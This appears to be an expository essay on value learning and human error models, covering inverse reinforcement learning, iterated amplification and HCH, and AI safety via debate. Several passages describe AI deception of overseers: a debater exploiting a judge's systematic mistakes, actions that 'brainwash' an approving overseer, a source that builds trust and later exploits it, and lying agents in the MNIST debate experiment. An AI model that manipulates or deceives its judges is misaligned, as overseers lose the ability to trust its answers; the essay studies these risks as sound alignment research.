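# Debate and Amplification as Implicit Models of Human Error

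## The 2018 objection: doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes

Value learning is one approach to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want. A value-learning system infers what people want from their behaviour or their answers, then acts on that inference. The approach appeals because nobody has to write out a powerful machine's goals by hand, a task in which even small slips can have bad results. *Value Learning*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey wanted to give a machine a pool of possible goals, each with a probability, instead of a single goal fixed in advance.

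In late 2018 Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, assembled a series of essays on value learning for the AI Alignment Forum. His own *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes the goal as learning what people care about so well that a machine, by pursuing it more capably, makes the world better for them than they could have made it themselves. Several of the essays that followed gave reasons to doubt that anyone could build such a machine. One reason is that, to do better than people by their own standards, a machine needs an *error model*, an explicit or implied account of which human judgments are mistakes, and nobody knows how to write one.

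### Inferring goals from behaviour

The main technique for value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. For example, it might use recordings of an expert driver to infer how the driver weighs speed against safety.

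Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give a probabilistic version in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another essay in the series. Let R be a candidate reward function, and let s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on be the situations a person meets and the actions the person takes in them. Then

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The first factor on the right is the plausibility of R before any observation. Each of the others is the probability that someone with reward function R would take the recorded action in the recorded situation. The recordings do not contain those probabilities, so the researcher has to assume them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the procedure as inverting a behavioural model, because the algorithm assumes how preferences produce behaviour and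 uses that assumption to infer preferences from behaviour. Every such system therefore contains a model of human error, even if it is only the trivial model in which people never err.

### Christiano's argument

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, presses this point hardest. It appeared in Shah's series on 3 November 2018, but Christiano had written it earlier for his blog on AI control. An essay by Steinhardt and Evans already refers readers to a post of his on the same theme. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) dates the original version of their essay to February 2017.

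Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" assumes that a value learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a certain person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find, from this table, any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. It is easy in the sense that data cannot run short and there is no need to guess how the person would behave in a new case, because the table already lists that case. Shah reads the assumption broadly enough to include placing people in simulated worlds with false memories and recording what they do. Christiano claims that even this problem remains wide open.

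By looking up each situation in the table, a machine can do exactly what the person would do. Imitating a good expert this way is often useful, but the machine also copies the person's mistakes, so if it plans a city from the table, it makes the same blunders the person would. The ordinary way to improve a learned model is to make its predictions more accurate, which can't help here because the predictions are already perfect.

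To do better than the person, the machine must depart from the table somewhere. If it departs in the wrong place, it overrides something the person wanted. It therefore needs a rule for which parts of the person's behaviour to throw out, and that rule is the error model. Any gain over imitation comes from this model, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

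The rule can't be learned by fitting it to data in the usual way, because two error models can reproduce the whole table and still disagree about which entries are mistakes, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Christiano also doubts that writing the rule by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and the most principled answer to "what is the brain optimizing?" may well be reproductive success, which doesn't tell us what people want. He allows that cognitive science might one day supply a better answer, but thinks it more likely to find that the question was badly posed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes the worry about fitting to data, giving a version in which even a preference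 for simple explanations fails to recover what a person wants from what the person does.

Christiano considered the general approach promising. He accepted that a crude error model is close enough to the truth in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, which may include getting a car from one point to another. He expected crude models to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where the consequences of a decision spread widely and where people would most want a machine that improves on human judgment.

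### Random noise and regular bias

The crude error model in common use treats people as noisy choosers: they tend to pick the better option, and they slip at random. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. If r(a) is the value of option a to the person, the model gives the probability of choosing it as

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses blindly, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. With only two options, the probability of choosing the first depends on β times the difference in value between them. The formula is still in everyday use; *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) builds on it, for example. It is also the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which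 developers tune chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

People make systematic errors as well as random ones. A *random error* varies each time a question is asked, so repetition and voting reduce it. A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that people reliably give to a certain kind of question, so repetition does not remove it.

Suppose Dana orders lunch from a screen that offers soup and pasta. She values soup more by one unit, and β is 1. If her only failing were noise, she would choose soup about 73% of the time, and the model would correctly estimate her preference for soup as ln(73/27), or about 1 unit. But suppose the screen always lists pasta first and Dana has a habit of tapping the first item, so she chooses pasta 80% of the time. The model would then estimate that she prefers pasta by ln(80/20), or about 1.39 units, when she actually prefers soup. Data from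 more lunches would only increase the model's confidence in this wrong estimate.

A rival model could add a term for the habit. If soup is worth one unit more than pasta and the first position adds 2.39 to whichever dish is there, pasta still comes out 1.39 ahead on this screen, and the model predicts the same 80 lunches as the first model. But a helpful machine using the rival model would order soup.

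An experimenter could test the two models by reversing the menu. When soup comes first, the rival model predicts that Dana will choose soup about 97 times in 100, while the original model still predicts pasta 80 times. The experiment would show that position affects her choices, but not that the effect is a mistake, since she might care about saving herself a moment's thought at lunch. Most people would readily call it a mistake, and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on what they already believe about menus and lunches. This is a small example of Christiano's point, which still holds with a complete table.

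### When the model of the person is wrong

A statistical model is misspecified when the truth lies outside the range of possibilities it includes. Steinhardt and Evans point out that inverse reinforcement learning is especially prone to this, because nobody observes the values it is trying to infer. The learner may be wrong about what a person can do or what the person knows. For example, a system that assumes people have full knowledge would infer that someone who walks to a café, unaware that it has closed, wanted a walk.

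Their most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she leaves it until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans had two models infer how much she valued finishing. The first assumed that she chose optimally apart from some unknown amount of random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it, meaning that finishing was worth less to her than the effort it would take. When she finally did the task, the model attributed her behavior to a high level of noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. The second model allowed for the possibility that Alice was a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives excessive weight to the immediate future. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

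The better model of human weakness gave a better inference, but Steinhardt and Evans knew which weakness to include. Predictive success is a poor guide to whether a learner has included the right ones. They imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on the hundredth. A system that believes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly, while a system that understands the goal but gets a few details wrong might do worse. Finer detail in the data, such as the particular way the person goes about the work, might eventually favour the right explanation. They take this possibility seriously but do not rely on it, because in language modelling simple models of word sequences had beaten models with a more faithful account of grammar.

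Their example of Bob, a long-term smoker, shows a problem that even unlimited data would not solve. Bob would continue to smoke even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of imagined circumstances, but it may still be false. Observers who judge that Bob is addicted and does not value smoking use their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

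*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in problems with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. The proof uses an adversarial case, in which the demonstrator's behaviour is distorted at exactly the actions the learner sees. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In simulated grid worlds, and in a lunar-landing game with demonstrations from ten people, better models of the demonstrator were associated with better estimates of the reward.

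Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. Their analysis suggests that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when the smoothness condition should hold, and that Hong and colleagues measure error by comparing the numerical values of two reward functions, which can be close even when the functions rank courses of action in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when the rankings agree, which is surely more relevant if a machine will act on the inferred reward.

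Christiano's objection does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Even the optimistic theorem guarantees a better reward estimate only to someone who has a better model of the person. In the landing game, the experimenters knew where the landing pad was, so they could see which manoeuvres were errors and check the inferred reward against the true one. Nobody can make those checks when the question is how a city should look, because nobody knows the true reward.

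The same dependence appears in an attempt to repair the noisy-choice model. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe that a fixed β treats human error as uniform noise. They use a language model to estimate how likely each human preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower β for the suspect ones so that these count for less. They report that a chatbot trained this way chooses unbiased answers more often, even when most of the training preferences are biased. But their test questions come from collections built around known biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, with an answer already marked as correct or least biased. The approach looks sensible where psychologists have agreed on what the mistake is, but it offers much less elsewhere.

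### Assisted judgment as a way out

Near the end of their essay, Steinhardt and Evans also suggest that a machine might be able to ignore the biases behind ordinary choices and predict what a person would choose after enough reflection. People tend to choose more in keeping with their values when they take more time over a decision, consult experts or try out the options. Steinhardt and Evans credit Christiano with some proposals along these lines.

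Christiano helped develop two of the best-known schemes for assisting human judgment. He proposed iterated amplification, which trains an AI to imitate a person who has help from copies of the current AI, then repeats the process with the improved AI. He also co-wrote the 2018 paper that introduced debate, a zero-sum game in which two AIs argue for rival answers and a judge picks the winner. Neither scheme includes a list of human biases. Both seem to treat the judgment a person reaches with the right help as the one to follow, and the person's unaided judgment as mistaken where it differs.

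With Christiano's imaginary table, this amounts to choosing which entries to consult. A table of what someone would do after *any* observations includes what they would do after hearing good advice, after an hour of argument from both sides, and after an hour of skilful manipulation. Treating some of these entries as authoritative means assuming something about when people go wrong. A discussion under Shah's essay came close to this point. One commenter suggested that an AI should first learn how a person would like to live while working out their values, and then learn the values only from lives of that kind. The reply was that this proposal has its own "mistake model", in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. The commenter answered that they were almost certainly mistaken about that too.

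Christiano's objection can also be raised against debate and amplification. They may answer it by needing no error model, or by containing one that is easier to defend than a list of human failings. Or they may have only moved the problem into the choice of what help a person should get.

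## Iterated amplification: the correct judgment is the one an assisted human would give

Christiano had been looking for a way around this problem since 2012, six years before his objection appeared in Shah's series. In each of his proposals, a machine follows the verdict a person would reach with some kind of help. The proposals differ in who the person is and what help they get. Those two choices determine which of the person's *raw judgments* (answers given without help) the machine will overrule in favour of *assisted judgments* (answers given with help).

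### From unlimited reflection to a few hours at a desk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying what is good by specifying a way to find out. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make one such specification precise enough for a machine to follow. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

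Christiano's summary on LessWrong, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, describes the basic idea, which is to adopt whatever values an emulation of a particular person would eventually settle on in an imaginary environment with powerful resources, including a computer with no limits on speed or memory. The person can take as long as they like before outputting a number, and the AI acts to make that number high. The AI never has to run the simulation, only to reason about how it would come out. Christiano thought that people facing a possible catastrophe might do well to leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

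The emulation only predicts what the person would do, and such a predictor is the one thing the value learner can have under Christiano's later objection. Christiano changes the person's circumstances and accepts the result, rather than trying to edit the person's mistakes out of the emulation. He later called this "explicit" extrapolation, which means looking at what a person would do in a particular "favorable" environment. The method therefore depends on somebody deciding which environments improve a person's judgment and which damage it.

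Readers on LessWrong soon suggested ways this environment could do damage. One compared it to being kidnapped and shut in a box for life with a moral question, which might produce mental illness or a wrong answer given out of spite. Another expected the person to create attractive company and put off the work indefinitely. Christiano replied to the first that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by building pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. But he raised a different worry, that the person would soon realise they were living in a hypothetical situation and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. We might call that change a corruption of the person's values, but it can't count as one under the 2012 definition, which accepts whatever the person settles on.

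In 2014 Christiano proposed a more modest target, the approval-directed agent. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* defines the quantity to be maximized roughly as

V(a) = how good the operator, after reflecting, would think action a is,

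and adds that both "the operator" and "upon reflection" still need formal definitions. A related essay, *Indirect decision theory*, applies the same idea to whole worlds, defining the value of a world as how good its author would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. Rating actions asks less of Hugh, who does not have to evaluate the future of the universe.

In the simplest version, Hugh's help is that he understands the situation and has a few hours to think. Christiano kept the time short on purpose. He wrote that thinking for a very long time might alter his priorities, whereas a few hours at his desk under normal conditions would probably not change his values or beliefs much. Each proposal therefore includes a view about when people go wrong. The 2012 proposal treats too little time as a source of error, and the 2014 proposal treats too much time as another. The second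 view seems sensible, but it comes from Christiano's knowledge of people, not from the formula.

With this modest target, Arthur plays the chess moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. He acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer, then making both more capable together. That requires a way to make Hugh a better judge without replacing him with someone else.

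### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's answer, from January 2016, was to let Hugh consult himself. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reposting of that essay, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the definition is just as circular:

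HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he may put further questions to HCH.

One commenter pointed out that many different machines might satisfy this equation, some of them strange. Suppose, for example, that Hugh always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply. Then any answer at all satisfies the equation. A limit on the number of calls avoids this. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* writes the limited version as

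f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n),

where H is the human, x is the problem, and each copy of H may call further copies up to a total of n. Somebody at the bottom of the tree must now answer without help, and HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. Ought distinguishes this from a chain, in which one copy works briefly, leaves notes for the next and disappears.

Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems. The judgment is still that of one person, helped only by copies of that person. Christiano hoped that practical versions would agree with the person's enlightened judgment, "e.g. as evaluated by HCH", at least when the person was suitably prudent and wise. The procedure is therefore checked against itself, on the condition that the person is prudent and wise, which the definition does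 not require.

### The training algorithm

Nobody can employ an unlimited tree of people. Iterated amplification tries to get the same answers from a trained model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines an "amplification operator", Amp(M), as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest form of the method trains M to imitate Amp(M), over and over:

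1. Start with a model, M₀, that can answer very easy questions roughly as the person would.
2. Give the person a harder question, which the person splits into subquestions.
3. Have the current model answer the subquestions.
4. Let the person combine those answers into an answer to the original question.
5. Train a new model to produce that final answer directly, without the person or the subquestions.
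6. Go back to step 2, using the new model as the assistant and asking harder questions.

In symbols, Mₖ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₖ). If training were perfect, M₁ would answer as Hugh does with M₀'s help, and M₂ would answer as Hugh does with M₁'s help, which amounts to Hugh supervising several Hughs who each have M₀. After k rounds, the model approximates a tree k levels deep, though a user calls it only once. The human does not need to take part every time, since developers can train a model to predict what the human would do in steps 2 and 4. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano had no major disagreements with, says that the resulting assistant should think in roughly the ways an HCH would approve of.

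Christiano did not think training on a person's approval was enough by itself, because it would only produce human-level reasoning about long-term consequences or about "what is good". In iterated amplification, any improvement beyond that level has to come from splitting questions and combining the answers.

### A value-laden question, two levels down

Suppose a town can afford either its swimming pool or a new night bus, and the council asks Hugh which to fund. Without help, Hugh would choose the bus, because the pool always looks empty when he walks past in the evening. With help, he splits the question into three and gives each part to a copy of himself. Each copy splits its part again, and the copies at the bottom answer *leaf questions*, which are small enough for a person to answer directly. Some of these copies read sections of the pool's 600 pages of records.

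| First level | Second level, with the answers | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses if the pool closes, and how badly? | How many people swim regularly? About 250, mostly in the morning. Where else could they go? Nowhere within an hour. Why do they come? Often for the company. | 250 people lose an important part of their week. |
| Who gains from the bus, and how much? | How many people would ride it? About 1,200. What do they do now? They wait for a lift or pay for a taxi. | 1,200 people save some time and money. |
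| How should a large loss to a few people weigh against a small gain to many? | Is it fair to take away one person's main company to save five people a taxi fare? No. Does it matter if the five are poorer? Somewhat. | The large loss comes first, unless the others are in much greater need. |

Hugh reads the three combined answers and decides to keep the pool. His raw judgment was a mistake by the standard of his assisted judgment. He made that mistake because he saw the pool at the wrong time of day and could not have read and remembered 600 pages before answering.

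Greta gets the same question and the same records. She asks her copies what the town pays for each visit to the pool, what it would pay for each bus journey, and which is cheaper. They read the records as carefully as Hugh's copies did and report the figures correctly. The bus is cheaper per person, so she chooses the bus. None of her copies asks why the morning swimmers come, because Greta would not think to ask.

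### What decomposition removes and what it keeps

Amplification can remove mistakes caused by lack of time, because a copy can spend an hour on a matter to which Hugh would have given a few seconds. Decomposition also reduces the burden on memory, because each copy needs to hold only its own question and a few answers. It can also fill gaps in Hugh's knowledge, but only if the missing fact is in a document or a copy can work it out from what Hugh already knows. For example, if nobody recorded why the swimmers come, the copies could only guess, however many there were.

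These are substantial gains, and the claim behind them is plausible, since people often improve their answers when they have more time and information. But splitting a question also requires judgment. Hugh decides which considerations deserve a subquestion, and his copies do the same at every level below him. He also decides how to weigh the answers. In the example he gave part of the weighing to a copy, but that copy consulted Hugh's own sense of fairness. Finally, each copy decides when to stop. If Hugh had also asked whether the swimmers would find other company within a year, he might have chosen the bus.

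The scheme therefore treats Hugh's raw judgment as mistaken when he would answer differently with enough copies of himself to consult. It cannot count his settled way of splitting, weighing or stopping as a mistake unless he has some tendency to question it. He might, for example, know that sad stories sway him and ask one copy to restate the case in figures alone. The tree would then catch an error that most of his copies would make. Whether he does so also depends on his dispositions, which is presumably why Christiano asked for someone prudent and wise. Christiano also noted that a more guarded person makes the system less capable, but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

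### Slips and misleading inputs

Errors can occur at many points in a large tree, so Christiano proposed two further steps, reliability amplification and security amplification. Each adds an assumption about the kind of mistakes people make.

Reliability amplification deals with random errors. Suppose Hugh's conclusion depends on 100 leaf answers, and each copy makes a mistake one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 answers are right is about 37 per cent. If three copies answer each leaf question and the majority wins, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. But voting makes systematic errors more likely. If 70 per cent of copies get a certain kind of question wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong about 78 per cent of the time. Splitting a large task into small decisions therefore protects against scattered, independent failures but not against many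 decisions going wrong together, which is especially likely with copies of one person or one model.

Security amplification deals with inputs that mislead people. A commenter on the approval-directed proposal noted that if a machine searches through enough descriptions of actions, it will find one that brainwashes Hugh into approving. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process generating the actions, which is the idea behind iterated amplification, but that a long enough search would still find cases he judges badly. Security amplification aims to make such cases harder to find. One way is to break up a suspicious input, such as a manipulative speech, so that no copy of Hugh sees the whole. A copy that reads only a sentence or two is exposed to much less of the manipulation.

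This assumes that short messages are safer than long ones, and that a manipulator can't build an equally effective message out of harmless-looking parts. It also loses some of what people learn from reading a whole text. A moving account of life in a prison might change Hugh's mind about sentencing, perhaps rightly, but splitting the account into individual sentences would block that influence too. Whoever decides how finely to split a text first needs a view about which influences improve Hugh's judgment.

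### The experiments of 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) first tested iterated amplification in machine-learning experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Human demonstrations and ratings can't train a system on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly, so their method builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. They report that it efficiently learned complex behaviours in algorithmic environments, where problems have exact rules and answers.

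Problems of that sort are well suited to decomposition. To find where a card ends up after sixteen identical shuffles, for example, one can ask where it is after eight, then ask the same question from its new position. Each question about eight shuffles splits into two questions about four, and so on. Each split is plainly correct, and nobody has to judge how much one consideration matters relative to another.

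Christiano and colleagues compare the method to expert iteration, in which a program uses search to improve on its first guess and then learns to make the improved choice directly. Game-playing programs trained this way also learn from who won. Iterated amplification uses no such external reward function, which makes it attractive for questions like the one about the pool, where there is no final score. Without an external reward, however, nothing outside the process corrects the result if the person combines the subanswers badly.

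The experiments therefore supported the claim that a model can learn a difficult skill from easier pieces without an outside score. This result was necessary for the larger proposal, but the tasks involved no human value judgments, so they could not test whether people split moral questions sensibly, whether two people with the same facts would reach the same answer, or whether a person's blind spots shrink or grow as the tree gets deeper. Researchers can compare a model's output on an algorithmic task with the known solution, but for the town's pool they would first have to agree on what the solution is.

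### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a long critique of the approach in March 2018, which MIRI published on its website with some of Christiano's replies. His general complaint was that the proposal left too many details unsettled. When he raised an objection, Christiano would give an answer that dealt with it but seemed to make another difficulty worse. Yudkowsky saw no single way to settle all the details that would make the whole scheme work, and he considered these difficulties severe.

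Yudkowsky also made the more specific objection that a trained model imitates a human inexactly. He granted that an exact imitation would be exactly as well aligned as the human, and he was willing to say that certain people, Christiano among them, were reasonably aligned and could be trusted with enormous power. But he called it "a pretty huge ask" for an inexact imitation to stay both smart and good, including under strange conditions such as being one clerk in a vast bureaucracy of copies.

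The last of these conditions would be a problem even with perfect copies. We trust a wise friend's judgment because we have seen the friend handle ordinary life, where they have memories, company and time to change their mind. A copy in the tree may receive one subquestion without knowing what it is for, answer it and vanish. Hugh's good character in ordinary life is some evidence of how he would behave in the tree, but people behave differently inside large organizations.

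Christiano replied that the aim was to preserve alignment step by step, rather than put it into an extremely powerful system all at once. If the current model is trustworthy, a person using it can be trusted to train a slightly stronger one. The gap between the best aligned system available and the system in training would always be small. He claimed that Yudkowsky had not properly accounted for this in his pessimism, but not that it made the problem easy. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 experiments, guessed Yudkowsky would respond that a learner capable of even the first step would already be powerful enough to develop dangerous aims of its own.

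A later comment in the discussion argued that progress in language modelling had made Yudkowsky's view of imitation look much worse than it did in 2018. This is a fair point about how closely a machine can copy what people write, but it does not settle how a copied person would behave in the bureaucracy. Christiano's step-by-step argument is about whether alignment is preserved from one model to the next. If the argument is right, Hugh's ways of weighing considerations and deciding when to stop are preserved too, including any we would regard as faults.

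### Could copies of an ordinary person match Ramanujan?

If one person's assisted judgment is the standard, it matters whether there are good judgments that no amount of self-consultation would reach. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu raised this issue using the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for solving problems by sudden insight, in a style other mathematicians had not seen before. Zhu saw no reason why breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps should reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results, though he accepted that such steps were enough to verify the results afterwards.

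The question matters to Christiano's programme because he believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has a property he calls ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation, meaning that it misses no relevant information the computation contains. Zhu's title uses "epistemically dominate" in the same sense.

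One commenter replied that the stories exaggerate Ramanujan's flashes of insight. Zhu had quoted a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately answered with a continued fraction that covered every case. But the condition simplifies to x² = n(n+1)/2, or (2n+1)² − 8x² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which has a standard connection with continued fractions. For n between 50 and 500, the solution is n = 288, x = 204. The commenter argued that an experienced mathematician might well see all this within a minute. He also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

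Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, took the problem more seriously. He guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer a theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan, work out why its methods succeeded, and reproduce them. This seemed possible to him, but he thought it might take a great deal of computation. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a constant multiple of the computing resources used by the process it was trying to match. Dai thought the requirement could easily grow faster than that, because HCH might first need new theory to explain an opaque algorithm. In a March 2019 follow-up, he concluded that if an overseer must understand everything a model does, training the model is rather like programming it by hand and may not keep up with less constrained methods.

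Christiano answered that HCH may rely on an intuition simply because it works. A copy of Hugh can ask whether a certain source of mathematical hunches has been right in the past, and trust its next hunch if the record is good. Extra work is needed when the source also has implications that nobody can check. The worst case is a source that gives true answers to earn trust and exploits it later, since its record would look excellent until then. Christiano conceded that the idea of universality was still fuzzy at this point and needed more research.

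This answer is fairly convincing for mathematics, where proofs show which of Ramanujan's claims were right. It helps much less with moral insight. Suppose Hugh and his society accept slavery, but one of his neighbours says that it is a grave wrong. Hugh's copies could ask whether the neighbour's moral intuitions have been reliable in the past. But they would have to check the neighbour's earlier verdicts against their own, and they would judge him wrong about slavery.

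## Debate: a judgment is a mistake if the judge would drop it after hearing the best objections

Greta chose the night bus because no copy of her thought to ask why people swim in the mornings. In debate, an AI can win by finding whatever would change her mind, so it might tell her about the swimmers without being asked. She would still decide how much they matter.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game for two AI agents and a human judge:

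1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win.

The judge also needs instructions, such as "reward the agent who said the most useful true thing." The agents can be two copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, much as programs learn to play Go. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate.

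The agents choose their own answers, so an agent that thinks its opponent has the right answer can give the same one. An agent loses if it abandons its answer midway or if its opponent exposes a flaw in any one of its arguments. These rules keep a debate short because it follows only one line of argument.

Under optimal play, each agent makes the statement that gives it the best chance of winning, assuming the other agent does the same. An answer that beats a careless opponent may have won only because the opponent missed a good objection, but an answer that wins under optimal play would have survived any objection. Irving and colleagues hope such answers will be honest, because they claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

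In the debate proposal, a debate ends when one agent gives up because it doesn't believe another statement would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure. At that point, the agents have reached something the judge can "correctly judge". This implies that a raw judgment is mistaken if the best objections would make the judge drop it and no reply would make the judge return to it.

This test may not settle some questions. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the method isn't working. Irving and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking judges for their opinion at several points. An agent may also argue that nobody can settle the question within the debate's limit, and the judge should reward it if it argues this well.

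### What a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a comparison to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. H returns 1 if it accepts a claim and 0 if it doesn't. The problems it can settle depend on the help it gets:

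- With no help, H settles a question q by computing H(q). These problems form the class P.
- If one agent can offer supporting material x, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that some x convinces H. These problems form the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.
- If a second agent can reply with y, the answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that some x convinces H whatever the reply.

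Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

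Their example of counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test a hundred. Alice must say how her total splits between the two halves of the range. She gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that count the same way. After at most seven splits, she is claiming that a single non-prime number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. If she had said 25, Bob would have had no error to point to.

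Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime. Alice wins by answering 26, and an agent that answers 25 loses, because its opponent can narrow the debate to whether 91 is prime, which the judge gets wrong. Skilful debaters make this worse because they are more likely to find the one number the judge is wrong about.

The theorem rules this case out by assumption. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it treats judges as "limited but free of error" and gives the agents unlimited computing power. The comparison therefore supports the idea that debate can make up for a judge's lack of time and memory, but not when the judge reliably gives wrong answers to small questions.

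### The digit experiment

In 2018, AI systems could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a program they had trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels (those in the pen strokes). It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

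They then kept the judge fixed and let two other programs, which could see the whole image, take turns revealing pixels to it. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but each could choose pixels that would mislead the judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the scoring rule favoured the dishonest program, which could try all nine false digits and won if any succeeded.

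In that version, the lying program had to name its digit before either program revealed a pixel. When it could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, the honest program's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Both versions used the same judge program, so the difference came from the rules.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered fairly widely across the digits. After debate, they were concentrated on 8 and 9, and a liar found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater therefore could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke. Debate removed much of the scattered error but left a systematic error that the rules kept debaters from correcting. The experimenters could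 see this error only because they had an *answer key*, an independent record of the right answers.

### An error model in words

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, say more about what makes a judgment about values mistaken. They describe human values, roughly, as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They then list four reasons why the answers people give to direct questions may need correcting:

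1. People have cognitive biases and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group, and they tend to answer from quick intuition.
2. They may lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury was malpractice, for example, takes both medicine and law.
3. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more thinking than a person can do.
4. The correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, where an investor hands money to a trustee who decides how much to return, the right amount may be at least half in one community and something else in another.

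Irving and Askell imagine a person who has all the knowledge in the world, as long as they like to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helps them avoid those biases. Alignment could be defined as "the answer they give then". Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers use for the point at which someone's general principles and particular judgments no longer conflict.

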